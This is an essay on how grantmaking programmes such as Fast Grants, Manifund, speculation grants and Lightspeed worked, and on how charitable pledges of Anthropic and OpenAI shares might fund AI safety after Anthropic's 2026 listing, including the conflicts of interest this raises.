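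- Scientists could apply if they ran their own research group and were already working on Covid-19. The form took less than 30 minutes.
- Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on the applications.
- At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but one or two enthusiasts were enough to carry it.
- Grantees could move the money to other Covid-19 research. In return, they published their results openly and sent a one-paragraph update each month.

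The first grants went out within 48 hours, and later rounds took up to two weeks. The founders raised more than $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants, an average of about $190,000 each if they spent it all. They accepted roughly 4% of some 6,000 applications, about the same share as the Future Fund accepted in its open call.

The reviewers' hours average out to only four to eight minutes per application. That was enough because the eligibility rules limited applications to scientists whom universities had already hired and given laboratories, so reviewers mostly had to decide whether the project was worth doing. Virtually none of the 4,000 applications that arrived in the first week were spam. The Future Fund also used a short form, but it let anyone apply and hoped to find people new to its fields, whose ability it had to judge for itself.

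In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen published some results from a survey of grant recipients. Of those who answered, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders doubted the first figure because they thought most recipients might have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that some quite important work had happened about six months sooner. A survey of the rejected scientists would have been a better test, since it could have shown how many did the work anyway.

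Some of the results were useful. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, and grants to sequencing laboratories helped the United States track new variants. But the programme did not make vaccines available sooner, and few of the US drug trials it funded took place. This was usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them, which can delay a project by months even when the funder decides in two days.

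### Why a small funder can be less careful

In a reply to Beckstead, Ian David Moss argued that the Future Fund should be held to a higher standard than Fast Grants because of its size. Fast Grants' $50 million was about 0.1% of what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent in a year, and a scientist rejected by Fast Grants could still apply to the NIH.

Moss's argument is persuasive about waste but less so about harm, because a dangerous experiment is equally dangerous whether its funder is small or large. The argument also assumes that the established system is working, but in May 2020 the press office at the University of California, Berkeley reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many Covid-19 proposals. For those researchers, Fast Grants was temporarily one of the main sources of money.

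Its founders did not recommend 48-hour decisions in all circumstances, but they thought other funders could move much faster than the NIH, which usually took 200 to 600 days.

### Manifund

Manifund, the charity that grew out of a Future Fund grant, revived regranting in 2023. It planned to give away about $2 million in six months through 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* predicted that most grants would take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

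They changed the Future Fund's design. They published every grant, with the regrantor's name and reasons. Anyone could post a project on the website, so applicants did not need to know a regrantor. Donors could choose which regrantors to support. The regrantors were volunteers, because one of the organisers suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives and looked bad.

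The openness soon led a reader to complain that a founder's girlfriend, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had received a $50,000 budget. The founder replied that they were now married, that she worked on the website, and that they both had budgets so they could test the product by using it. He invited readers to judge her grants. The conflict of interest remained, but under the Future Fund's rules outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

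Manifund's regrantors started slowly, as the Future Fund's had, but in the cycle that began in spring 2025 they used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. By mid-2026 the programme had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, less than a tenth of the Future Fund's average regrant.

Manifund has also reviewed its own grants in public. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked three favourites and three that were a poor fit for regranting:

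| Recipient of a poor-fit grant | Amount | Regrantor | Richardson's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a new test of AI models | $200,000 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The plan was confidential, and the test might speed up AI progress |
| AI Frontiers, a publication | $250,000 | Dan Hendrycks | Hendrycks led the organisation behind it |
| SaferAI, a policy group | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Its leaders might be too inexperienced for its rate of growth |

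A colleague noticed that in each of these grants, a very busy regrantor had given a large sum to an organisation that already had money. Neither reviewer thought the grants were bad, but both thought other funders could have made them just as well, so the grants were poor evidence for having regrantors.

Hendrycks objected to being on the list and pointed to a similar earlier grant of $190,000 for a test of whether AI models hold dangerous knowledge. In 2026 Manifund listed that grant among its greatest successes. A rule against regrantors funding projects close to them might have blocked one of the programme's best grants as well as one of its most doubtful.

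*Regranting in 2026* is more enthusiastic but less convincing. Four regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to Timaeus, a group studying how structure forms inside AI models during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated the $143,000 like an investment in a start-up and calculated that its value had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole programme had cost.

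That calculation measures how much another funder was willing to spend, and nobody yet knows what Resolution's research will achieve. Manifund was also raising money at the time, and it chose this example after seeing which grant had succeeded. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding anyway, so the regrantors may mainly have bought it a head start of several months, which is still a good return on $143,000 if the research matters.

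Timaeus illustrates the theory behind regranting, because its main backer, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its founder and knew things about him that an ordinary donor would not. But this advantage may be rarer than the theory implies. Becker reports in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that only one of his grants came from asking his network for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he already had. The latter, one of his best-known grants, paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Robert Long, who went on to found Eleos AI, an organisation that studies whether AI systems might have welfare.

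The programme also didn't always back unknown projects. The largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, a research group that five regrantors already admired. It received $365,000, almost a fifth of the money. Four regrantors gave Lightcone $135,000, and two of them mentioned that it struggled to get money from the usual funders. Regrantors can be useful for supporting such groups too, but that has little to do with finding people early.

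### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally gives money in rounds that take months. For urgent requests, it lets individuals called speculators approve grants alone, then guards against careless spending by judging their choices in the next round. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from an initial $4 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The money came from Jaan Tallinn. A speculator could approve a grant within a week of the request, although the fund did not promise a date.

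The fund explains the scoring with an invented speculator, Alice:

1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000.
2. In the next round, evaluators estimate what the grant was worth compared with the best dollar anyone gave in that round. They decide it was worth as much as $33,000 of those best dollars. If Alice is one of the evaluators, the fund leaves out her scores.
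3. Tallinn chooses how much to add to all the speculators' budgets. In this example, he adds $3 for every $1 of value.
4. Alice's budget grows by $99,000, to $249,000.

With that multiplier, Alice would have broken even on a grant worth just under $17,000 in best dollars. So if the multiplier is generous, even a mediocre grant can increase someone's budget. Speculators still have reason to choose well, because everyone gets the same multiplier and better grants earn more.

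The Future Fund had also planned to reward regrantors whose projects it later supported, but this system uses a published formula and produces a verdict within months. But evaluators are still giving an opinion about a young project, so a speculator can build a large budget by predicting what Tallinn's advisers will like, even if the projects later fail.

In the reverse of the Future Fund's approach, this fund requires more information from applicants who want money faster, because they must also complete the full application for the next round. The speculation grant is deducted from any later award, so an organisation that has already received $50,000 and is then recommended for $200,000 in the round gets another $150,000. Applicants who receive a speculation grant are also guaranteed consideration in the round, so the speculators also serve as a first screen for the slower process.

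Eighteen speculators have let the fund publish their names, and six of them give email addresses. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and exposing every speculator to requests, although more than half of all the speculators remain anonymous. The fund does not seem to have published a review of how the speculators' grants turned out.

### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, tried to combine these ideas in the summer of 2023. He had worked on two other funds and thought applicants waited too long, often with no news. Donors made this worse with what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would pay. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) announced $5 million in funding, an application form that should take one or two hours, and an answer within 60 days. Applicants who needed money sooner could ask for a response within 14 days, an option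 that relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators.

About five evaluators each decided how much every project deserved. A program then dealt with overlaps. If four evaluators each wanted to give the same organisation $1,000, it received $1,000 in total, and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Donors could see the evaluators' reasoning and could still withdraw.

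Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard of earlier rounds he had worked on, and Lightspeed eventually gave away around $10 million. The Future Fund had struggled to find enough good projects for its money in 2022, but a similar invitation a year later drew more good projects than the donors could pay for.

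Accounts of the round's speed differ. In the discussion *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, one commenter recalled that decisions took much longer than expected, but praised the organisers for communicating well. Habryka replied that everyone had heard about urgent funding within two weeks and that the final decisions were at most a week or two late. The commenter also thought it unwise to name a programme after its speed when everyone else was failing to move quickly.

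Lightspeed has not run again, largely because nobody paid for the work of running it. The five evaluators received $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of staff time. Habryka estimated that he would need around $500,000 a year to continue, or 5% of what the first round gave away. Open Philanthropy had decided to support Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. The Future Fund's collapse also helped to end Lightspeed, one of its successors. Habryka said that giving away millions "didn't combine very well with being sued by FTX".

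### Hiring staff instead

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team gave about $40 million in 2024 and expected to give more than $140 million in 2025. Its headcount tripled over roughly the same period. In Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a member of the team reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team roughly tripled its spending on both excellent and borderline grants.

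Jake Mendel argued that this was possible because grantmakers do more than choose among the applications they receive. He spent most of his time trying to get better applications by describing research he wanted to fund, approaching researchers or urging applicants to aim higher. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct, and later raised money from investors. The founders told Mendel they would probably not have aimed so high without him.

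A colleague supported this point, and thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else there knew those fields as well. A new specialist could therefore make good grants in an area the team had neglected, which would explain why returns had not fallen.

The claim about impact is useful because the team that made it had seen both the grants and the rejected proposals, and did not report running out of good projects at $40 million. But it is an impression from a team that was trying to recruit, and most of the 2025 grants were too new to have produced much. The team also judged impact by its own standards. A critic in the comments thought most of its grantmakers lacked a good understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If the critic is right, the value per dollar could have been equally disappointing in both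 years.

Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving also wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the opportunities in technical safety looked much better than they had in 2021. When a field improves, the average return on grants can stay level while the return on additional money falls. For example, a hypothetical team gives $40 million in its first year and does 10 units of good per million dollars. The next year, it gives $140 million. Better projects raise the value of the first $40 million to 15 units per million, but the other $100 million does only 8 units per million. The average is still 10, although the added money does just over half as much good per dollar as the first $40 million.

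A more informative test would have outside experts rate a random sample of grants from both years without telling them which year each came from. Even that could not show whether the new staff caused the growth, since an organisation that plans to spend more usually hires more people.

Growth continued in 2026. The organisation had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, a broader category than Mendel's. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The growth came partly from hiring, but also from shorter investigations and much larger grants. For example, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days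 after the first conversation.

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That is fewer approvals than the Future Fund formally required in 2022. Coefficient Giving has more experienced staff and knows many of its grantees well, which makes quick decisions safer. But it is also the field's largest funder, the kind that Moss thought should be most careful about its procedures.

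### Staff, delegates or shorter forms?

The programmes differed enormously in how much money each decision-maker handled.

| Programme | Money | People choosing grants | Money per person | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, 2020 | $50 million | 20 | $2.5 million | 48 hours, later two weeks |
| Future Fund regranting, to mid-June 2022 | $31 million | 100 or more | $0.3 million | 72 hours after a recommendation |
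| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $10 million | About 5 | $2 million | 60 days, or 14 if urgent |
| Speculation grants, early 2025 | $20 million available | About 40 | $0.5 million | From one week |
| Manifund, 2025 cycle | $2 million | 13 | $0.15 million | Under two weeks, by its 2023 estimate |
| Open Philanthropy's technical team, 2025 | $140 million | 3 | $47 million | No published target |

Much of the gap comes from the size of the budgets. Manifund's regrantors spent nearly everything they had, so the table does not show how much more they could have handled. They also worked part-time. If each spent a tenth of a working week on grants, working full-time at the same rate would bring their output to about $1.5 million a year, still a thirtieth of what an Open Philanthropy investigator handled. Grant size probably explains the rest, since checking a $1 million proposal does not take a hundred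 times as long as checking one for $10,000.

Shorter application forms explain the least about how some funders managed to move quickly and do well. Fast Grants did well with a short form, but it accepted only working scientists. The Future Fund's short form brought in mostly unsuitable applications, and speculation grants are quick even though applicants must fill in a long form. Short forms are still worth using because they save applicants' time. Of the scientists who answered the Fast Grants survey, 57% spent more than a quarter of their time applying for money. The fast programmes all let one or two people approve a grant without persuading a committee.

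Having staff best explains how funders moved large sums. None of the programmes that relied on delegates after 2022 came close to $140 million a year. An organisation will usually trust a carefully chosen employee with far more money than it would a volunteer, and the employee has time to develop a large project with the people who will run it. But the evidence comes mainly from one organisation's assessment of its own work, and no donor has offered regrantors a comparable sum since the Future Fund closed.

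Delegates seem better suited to small, early grants, such as the one to Robert Long. But there may be fewer of them than the list of programmes suggests, because some work for more than one. Lightspeed borrowed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, and a new programme for small AI safety grants recruited three of Manifund's regrantors as its first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*. An applicant rejected by one programme may therefore be judged by the same person at the next.

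Regranting can also draw on people a funder cannot hire. Mendel was the last candidate under consideration when Open Philanthropy offered him his job, because most people who could do it well would rather stay in research. The critic who had faulted the team's technical understanding later sent the team about ten names. Many of those people did not want to give up their current work but were interested in regranting.

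## Does the money from AI companies resemble the money of 2022?

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. By then the company, its founders and its staff had promised some of their shares to charity or other public benefit. At the offer price of $83, the promised shares were worth about $248 billion, roughly ten times Bankman-Fried's paper fortune in mid-2022. OpenAI's charitable foundation holds a stake of similar size. Most of Anthropic's insiders can't give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

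### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

The $248 billion combines four promises, some much firmer than others.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders: 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: 5% of the company | $70 billion | Shares contributed, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable |
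| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Depends on each person's arrangements | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Set out in company plans | Follows the staff pledges |

The figures are based on share counts and estimates reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic's listing documents describe the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

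By giving their shares away, the founders would give up a lot of money but little control. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder keeps a say over those votes by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

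The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) defends this form as a way to switch between different kinds of giving. Unlike a private foundation in the United States, such a company does not have to pay out a minimum each year or spend only on charitable purposes. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% from a baseline, reportedly the offer price.

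About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledges of shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The estimated match is 2.3 times the pledges overall, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from the longer-serving group.

A lock-up, the period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell, and often may not give away, most of their shares, delays most of these gifts. For most Anthropic shareholders, it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though they can release some shares around day 180.

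All four promises rise and fall with the share price.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Fund, staff pledges and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| 19 November, early trading | About $95 | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $197 billion | About $162 billion |

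The last row uses Fortune's report that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. Less than a week earlier, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion at the first day's close to nearer $1 trillion. In February, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A charity budget based on any one of these figures could be badly wrong within a few months.

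### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI and can appoint its board. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the foundation the largest US charity by assets.

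More recent figures are less certain. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2026, which looks out of date because it is below the end-of-2025 value. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of its assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the most recent eight months of 2026 and paid out hundreds of millions. The Future Fund had said that $1 billion was the most it could in principle deploy in a year.

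A donor can spend a lot on "AI" without spending it on safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes, including medical research and "AI resilience", which supports technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The foundation has also given $50 million to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets that are exploring uses of AI, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

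### How much will go to AI safety?

The largest donors have said very little about this. Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of a possible use for the Public Benefit Fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's published totals do not show how much of the $1 billion is for AI resilience.

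The staff pledges are the most likely source of a large increase. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and longer-serving staff account for most of the pledged value. But people from that community also give to other causes. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the philosopher Peter Singer hopes for large gifts to fight extreme poverty, and that the head of a charity for wild animals expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

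At the offer price, the staff pledges and the match come to about $66 billion. AI safety would gain about $330 million a year if it received 5% of that over ten years, and about $2.7 billion a year if it received 20% over five years. Coefficient Giving expected its own commitments to the field to pass $1 billion in 2026. The new money could add a third to that amount or more than triple it, not counting anything from the founders, the Public Benefit Fund or OpenAI.

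Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. Pollard called the estimate napkin maths. The sum is about 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025, and the most important caveat may be that it is only what donors intend to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

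### How it compares with 2022

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Lab-derived money, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A company whose founder was convicted of fraud | Shares in companies that sell widely used products |
| Donors | Bankman-Fried and three colleagues | Seven founders, perhaps 2,600 staff, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation |
| Price risk | One cryptocurrency fortune | Mostly two companies in one industry |
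| Already set aside | No known endowment | The OpenAI Foundation's stake and, less firmly, Anthropic's fund |
| Who decides | A few staff, helped by regrantors | Many individuals, their advisers and two bodies tied to the companies |
| People judging grants | About five staff and more than 100 part-time regrantors | An estimated 30 to 60 serious evaluators of AI safety grants worldwide |
| Deadline | At least $100 million within the year | No legal deadline, but many donors expect AI to change the world soon |
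| Conflicts of interest | Few grantees worked on the donor's industry | Many grantees study, criticise or try to slow it |

The clearest improvement over 2022 is that the money comes from a lawful source. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Jeff Kaufman, a charity director, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares the way FTX's estate clawed back Future Fund grants.

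Kaufman is probably right about gifts from staff. US law gives less protection to gifts from companies, but Anthropic's match and its Public Benefit Fund consist of its own shares. Giving away new shares dilutes a company's shareholders but takes little from its creditors. After Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense to prospective investors, Weinberg described the cost to shareholders in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

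A lawful fortune can still lose much of its value before it is donated. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, a founder could honour the pledge in full and still give only a fifth of what charities had expected.

Having more donors reduces this risk less than it seems to. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the wild animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But 2,600 people who all hold Anthropic shares would lose money at the same time if the shares fell, even if they judge projects independently. The field's largest existing funder is also exposed, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

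Even the independence of judgement could shrink, because new donors with demanding jobs may simply give their money to Coefficient Giving or Longview to distribute. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna through what is now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who can "correct our blind spots", and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". If most new donors follow its recommendations anyway, they will add few new opinions about how to spend the money.

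### Who will judge the grants?

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimated in early 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Longview had only six people working on AI grants in November 2025. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalled regularly seeing proposals wait too long or fail, even though they seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them.

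If each of those 30 to 60 people could distribute $47 million a year, the average per person on Open Philanthropy's technical team in 2025, together they could distribute $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. That would just about cover the higher estimate of new staff money, but only if they stopped distributing the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving already gives. Most of them probably couldn't work at that rate, since it depends on making large grants to organisations the funder knows well.

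The estimate may understate how many people could do the work. It counts people who already evaluate grants seriously, but the Future Fund found more than 100 part-time regrantors within a few months. Anthropic's staff also include some of the world's best judges of technical safety research. An engineer who reads interpretability papers every week may not need a foundation's help to judge which teams are good.

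These donors lack time and, outside their speciality, knowledge. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one corner of technology have usually had little chance to understand a community's problems. But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone.

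That expertise helps most with technical research. It is less useful for judging a campaign in Congress or deciding whether a young organisation has a competent manager, which the Future Fund's staff often had to do.

### What deadline do the donors feel?

The Future Fund's staff had promised to spend at least a set amount within the year. Anthropic's donors have made no such promise, and the lock-up means most of them have until May 2027 to prepare, which is longer than the Future Fund's staff gave themselves to plan.

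Many of these donors nevertheless feel great urgency. Soskis thinks AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" that should make its owners act faster than earlier generations of rich people. For someone who expects the most dangerous period to begin in 2027, a six-month wait is a serious loss, and a gift in 2035 may do almost no good.

Some current and former Anthropic employees already have cash despite the lock-up, because the company let them sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Kaufman also pointed out that donors with money from elsewhere have reason to give early. If billions arrive next year, a dollar given now can pay for work that few others can fund yet.

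Once the lock-up ends, the larger risk may be delay. Donors can put shares in a donor-advised fund and get a tax deduction immediately, but no law sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity. Americans held more than $326 billion in these accounts in 2024, and over a third of the accounts make no grants in a typical year. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides these accounts to Anthropic's staff, told Pollard that people in AI are already giving. But he has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and a gift to an account counts as giving even if the money stays there for a decade.

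David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. But he told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and have too many options. In 2022 people worried that a new fund was spending too fast. The same worry may apply to a few donors in 2027, while most of the money has yet to be donated.

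### Can shareholders fund their company's critics?

Hardly any of the Future Fund's grantees studied cryptocurrency, so their success would not have made FTX less valuable. Some funders already had links to AI companies. FTX owned a large stake in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who set Open Philanthropy's new funding bar after the crash, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But neither Bankman-Fried's nor Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

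Lab-derived money comes from the companies that safety groups are trying to change. An evaluator may find a new model too dangerous to release, or a campaigner may persuade legislators to ban it. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

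A pledge to give shares away reduces a donor's conflict of interest but does not remove it. After giving away 80% of their shares, the founders would still hold shares worth about $28 billion at the offer price, or roughly $4 billion each.

The pledge also creates a second conflict, between one good cause and another. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, with a three-for-one match, charities can expect $20 million. If a new safety law then cuts the share price by 20%, the employee loses $1 million and the charities lose $4 million. Even a selfless employee would have a reason to oppose the law, unless they thought it would do more good than the lost donations. Charities that expect the money have the same reason, even if they own no shares.

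In March, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, predicted that money would go to alignment research, tests that feed into Anthropic's own safety policy and pragmatic plans to govern AI. It said that campaigners for a pause, such as PauseAI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would probably get little. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down.

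This pattern could arise without any bias. Someone who thought a pause was the best way to reduce the danger would be less likely to take a job at Anthropic, and people who work there would favour technical research even if they owned no shares. Financial interest and sincere belief would lead to the same grants, so we cannot tell from a list of grants which one motivated the donors. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient Giving may simply disagree with her about a pause.

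If most of the money comes from people who share one company's view of the problem, whatever the reason, the work that would be most useful if that view is wrong will be the hardest to fund. Some effective altruists also fear that researchers will avoid writing in favour of a pause, and that advisers will stop recommending pause campaigns to their other clients. Many people in the movement own AI shares, so the donors are not the only ones with a financial stake.

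Donations from AI company employees are most sensitive when they go to groups that check the companies' claims. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

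Organisations handle this differently:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it usually applies stricter limits in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from companies that build frontier AI and from their employees.
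- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy in March on donations from these companies' staff.

METR's refusals are the best evidence of independence, because they cost it money. Such rules will cost more as lab-derived money makes up more of the field's income. A group that refuses this money may have to compete for a shrinking share of the total or rely more on Coefficient Giving.

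The donors' own record is harder to interpret. By March, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four politicians, including prominent supporters of AI safety laws. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. These donations show that people who profit from AI will pay to have it regulated. But the employees largely backed the same side as their employer, so their gifts are weak evidence of whether they would support a law that Anthropic opposed. Gifts to groups that want to stop the company's work would be much better evidence, but most staff can't make large ones until the lock-up ends.

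Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than most to limit their conflict of interest. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally. Whoever controls the non-profit, which the couple have not named, will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

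## Which lessons from 2022 should the new donors follow?

Effective altruists began debating this question about a year before Anthropic listed its shares. In December 2025, one reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought the debate was premature. The reader gave a 50% chance each to Anthropic listing within two years, rich shareholders then giving heavily to the movement's own funds, and worrying in advance being helpful. The combined chance was about 12%, though the reader called the numbers arbitrary. Anthropic has since gone public, so by the same reasoning the combined chance is now 25%.

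The reader added that people would worry much less if Bankman-Fried had made his billions honestly, by selling vegan ice cream. That is probably true, but a fortune made honestly can also collapse, and people can still flatter its owner.

### A few funds or many regrantors?

ElliotTep of Senterra Funders, which advises donors on animal charities, argued for giving through funds in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* (2026). He asked charities not to pitch directly to Anthropic's staff. Each charity has a reason to pitch, but if hundreds do, they all have to hire fundraisers and the donors spend their evenings hearing pitches. If 300 charities each met the same donor for half an hour, the meetings would take 150 hours, while meetings with 15 funds would take less than eight. Most of the employees he had spoken to wanted to find a fund manager they trusted, and some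 found direct pitches stressful.

Abraham Rowe replied that this would prevent some bad grants but also some of the best ones. Rowe argued that there are few funds and they hold similar views, so a few dozen people would end up deciding almost everything. Rowe thought the Future Fund's regrantors had greatly changed "what people thought was on the table", but accepted that a similar programme would bring more waste and grift. Another reader, who had almost received a regrant in 2022, wanted more such experiments but guessed that they wasted a lot of money.

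Neither side can prove much from 2022. The fund's staff liked most of the regrants, but nobody measured how much was wasted or how many good projects a few conventional funds would have missed. Most of Anthropic's staff have neither the time nor the wish to set up a similar programme, so someone would have to run it for them. Lightspeed Grants' running costs were about 5% of what it gave away. At that rate, a $100 million programme would cost $5 million to run.

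A reader named Nick pointed out that ElliotTep's job was to raise money for the funds he was recommending, and found it "icky" that anyone was courting people who had not asked for advice. ElliotTep accepted the scrutiny but said donors had told him they preferred funds, and that he was happy to introduce donors to individual charities if they asked. Several readers suggested funding circles, in which donors look at applications together but each decides what to support. A circle takes more of a donor's time than a fund, but much less than hearing every pitch alone.

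The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich defended intermediaries for a different reason in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation with Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger in Asterisk. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. They might manage all three by giving through an organisation that already has the staff.

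A donor could give most of the money through staffed funds and set aside a tenth for regrantors chosen because they disagree with those funds. The regrantors could waste at most a tenth of the budget. If they found projects that the funds later wanted to support, that would be better evidence for regranting than anything the 2022 experiment produced.

### Should funders hire before the money arrives?

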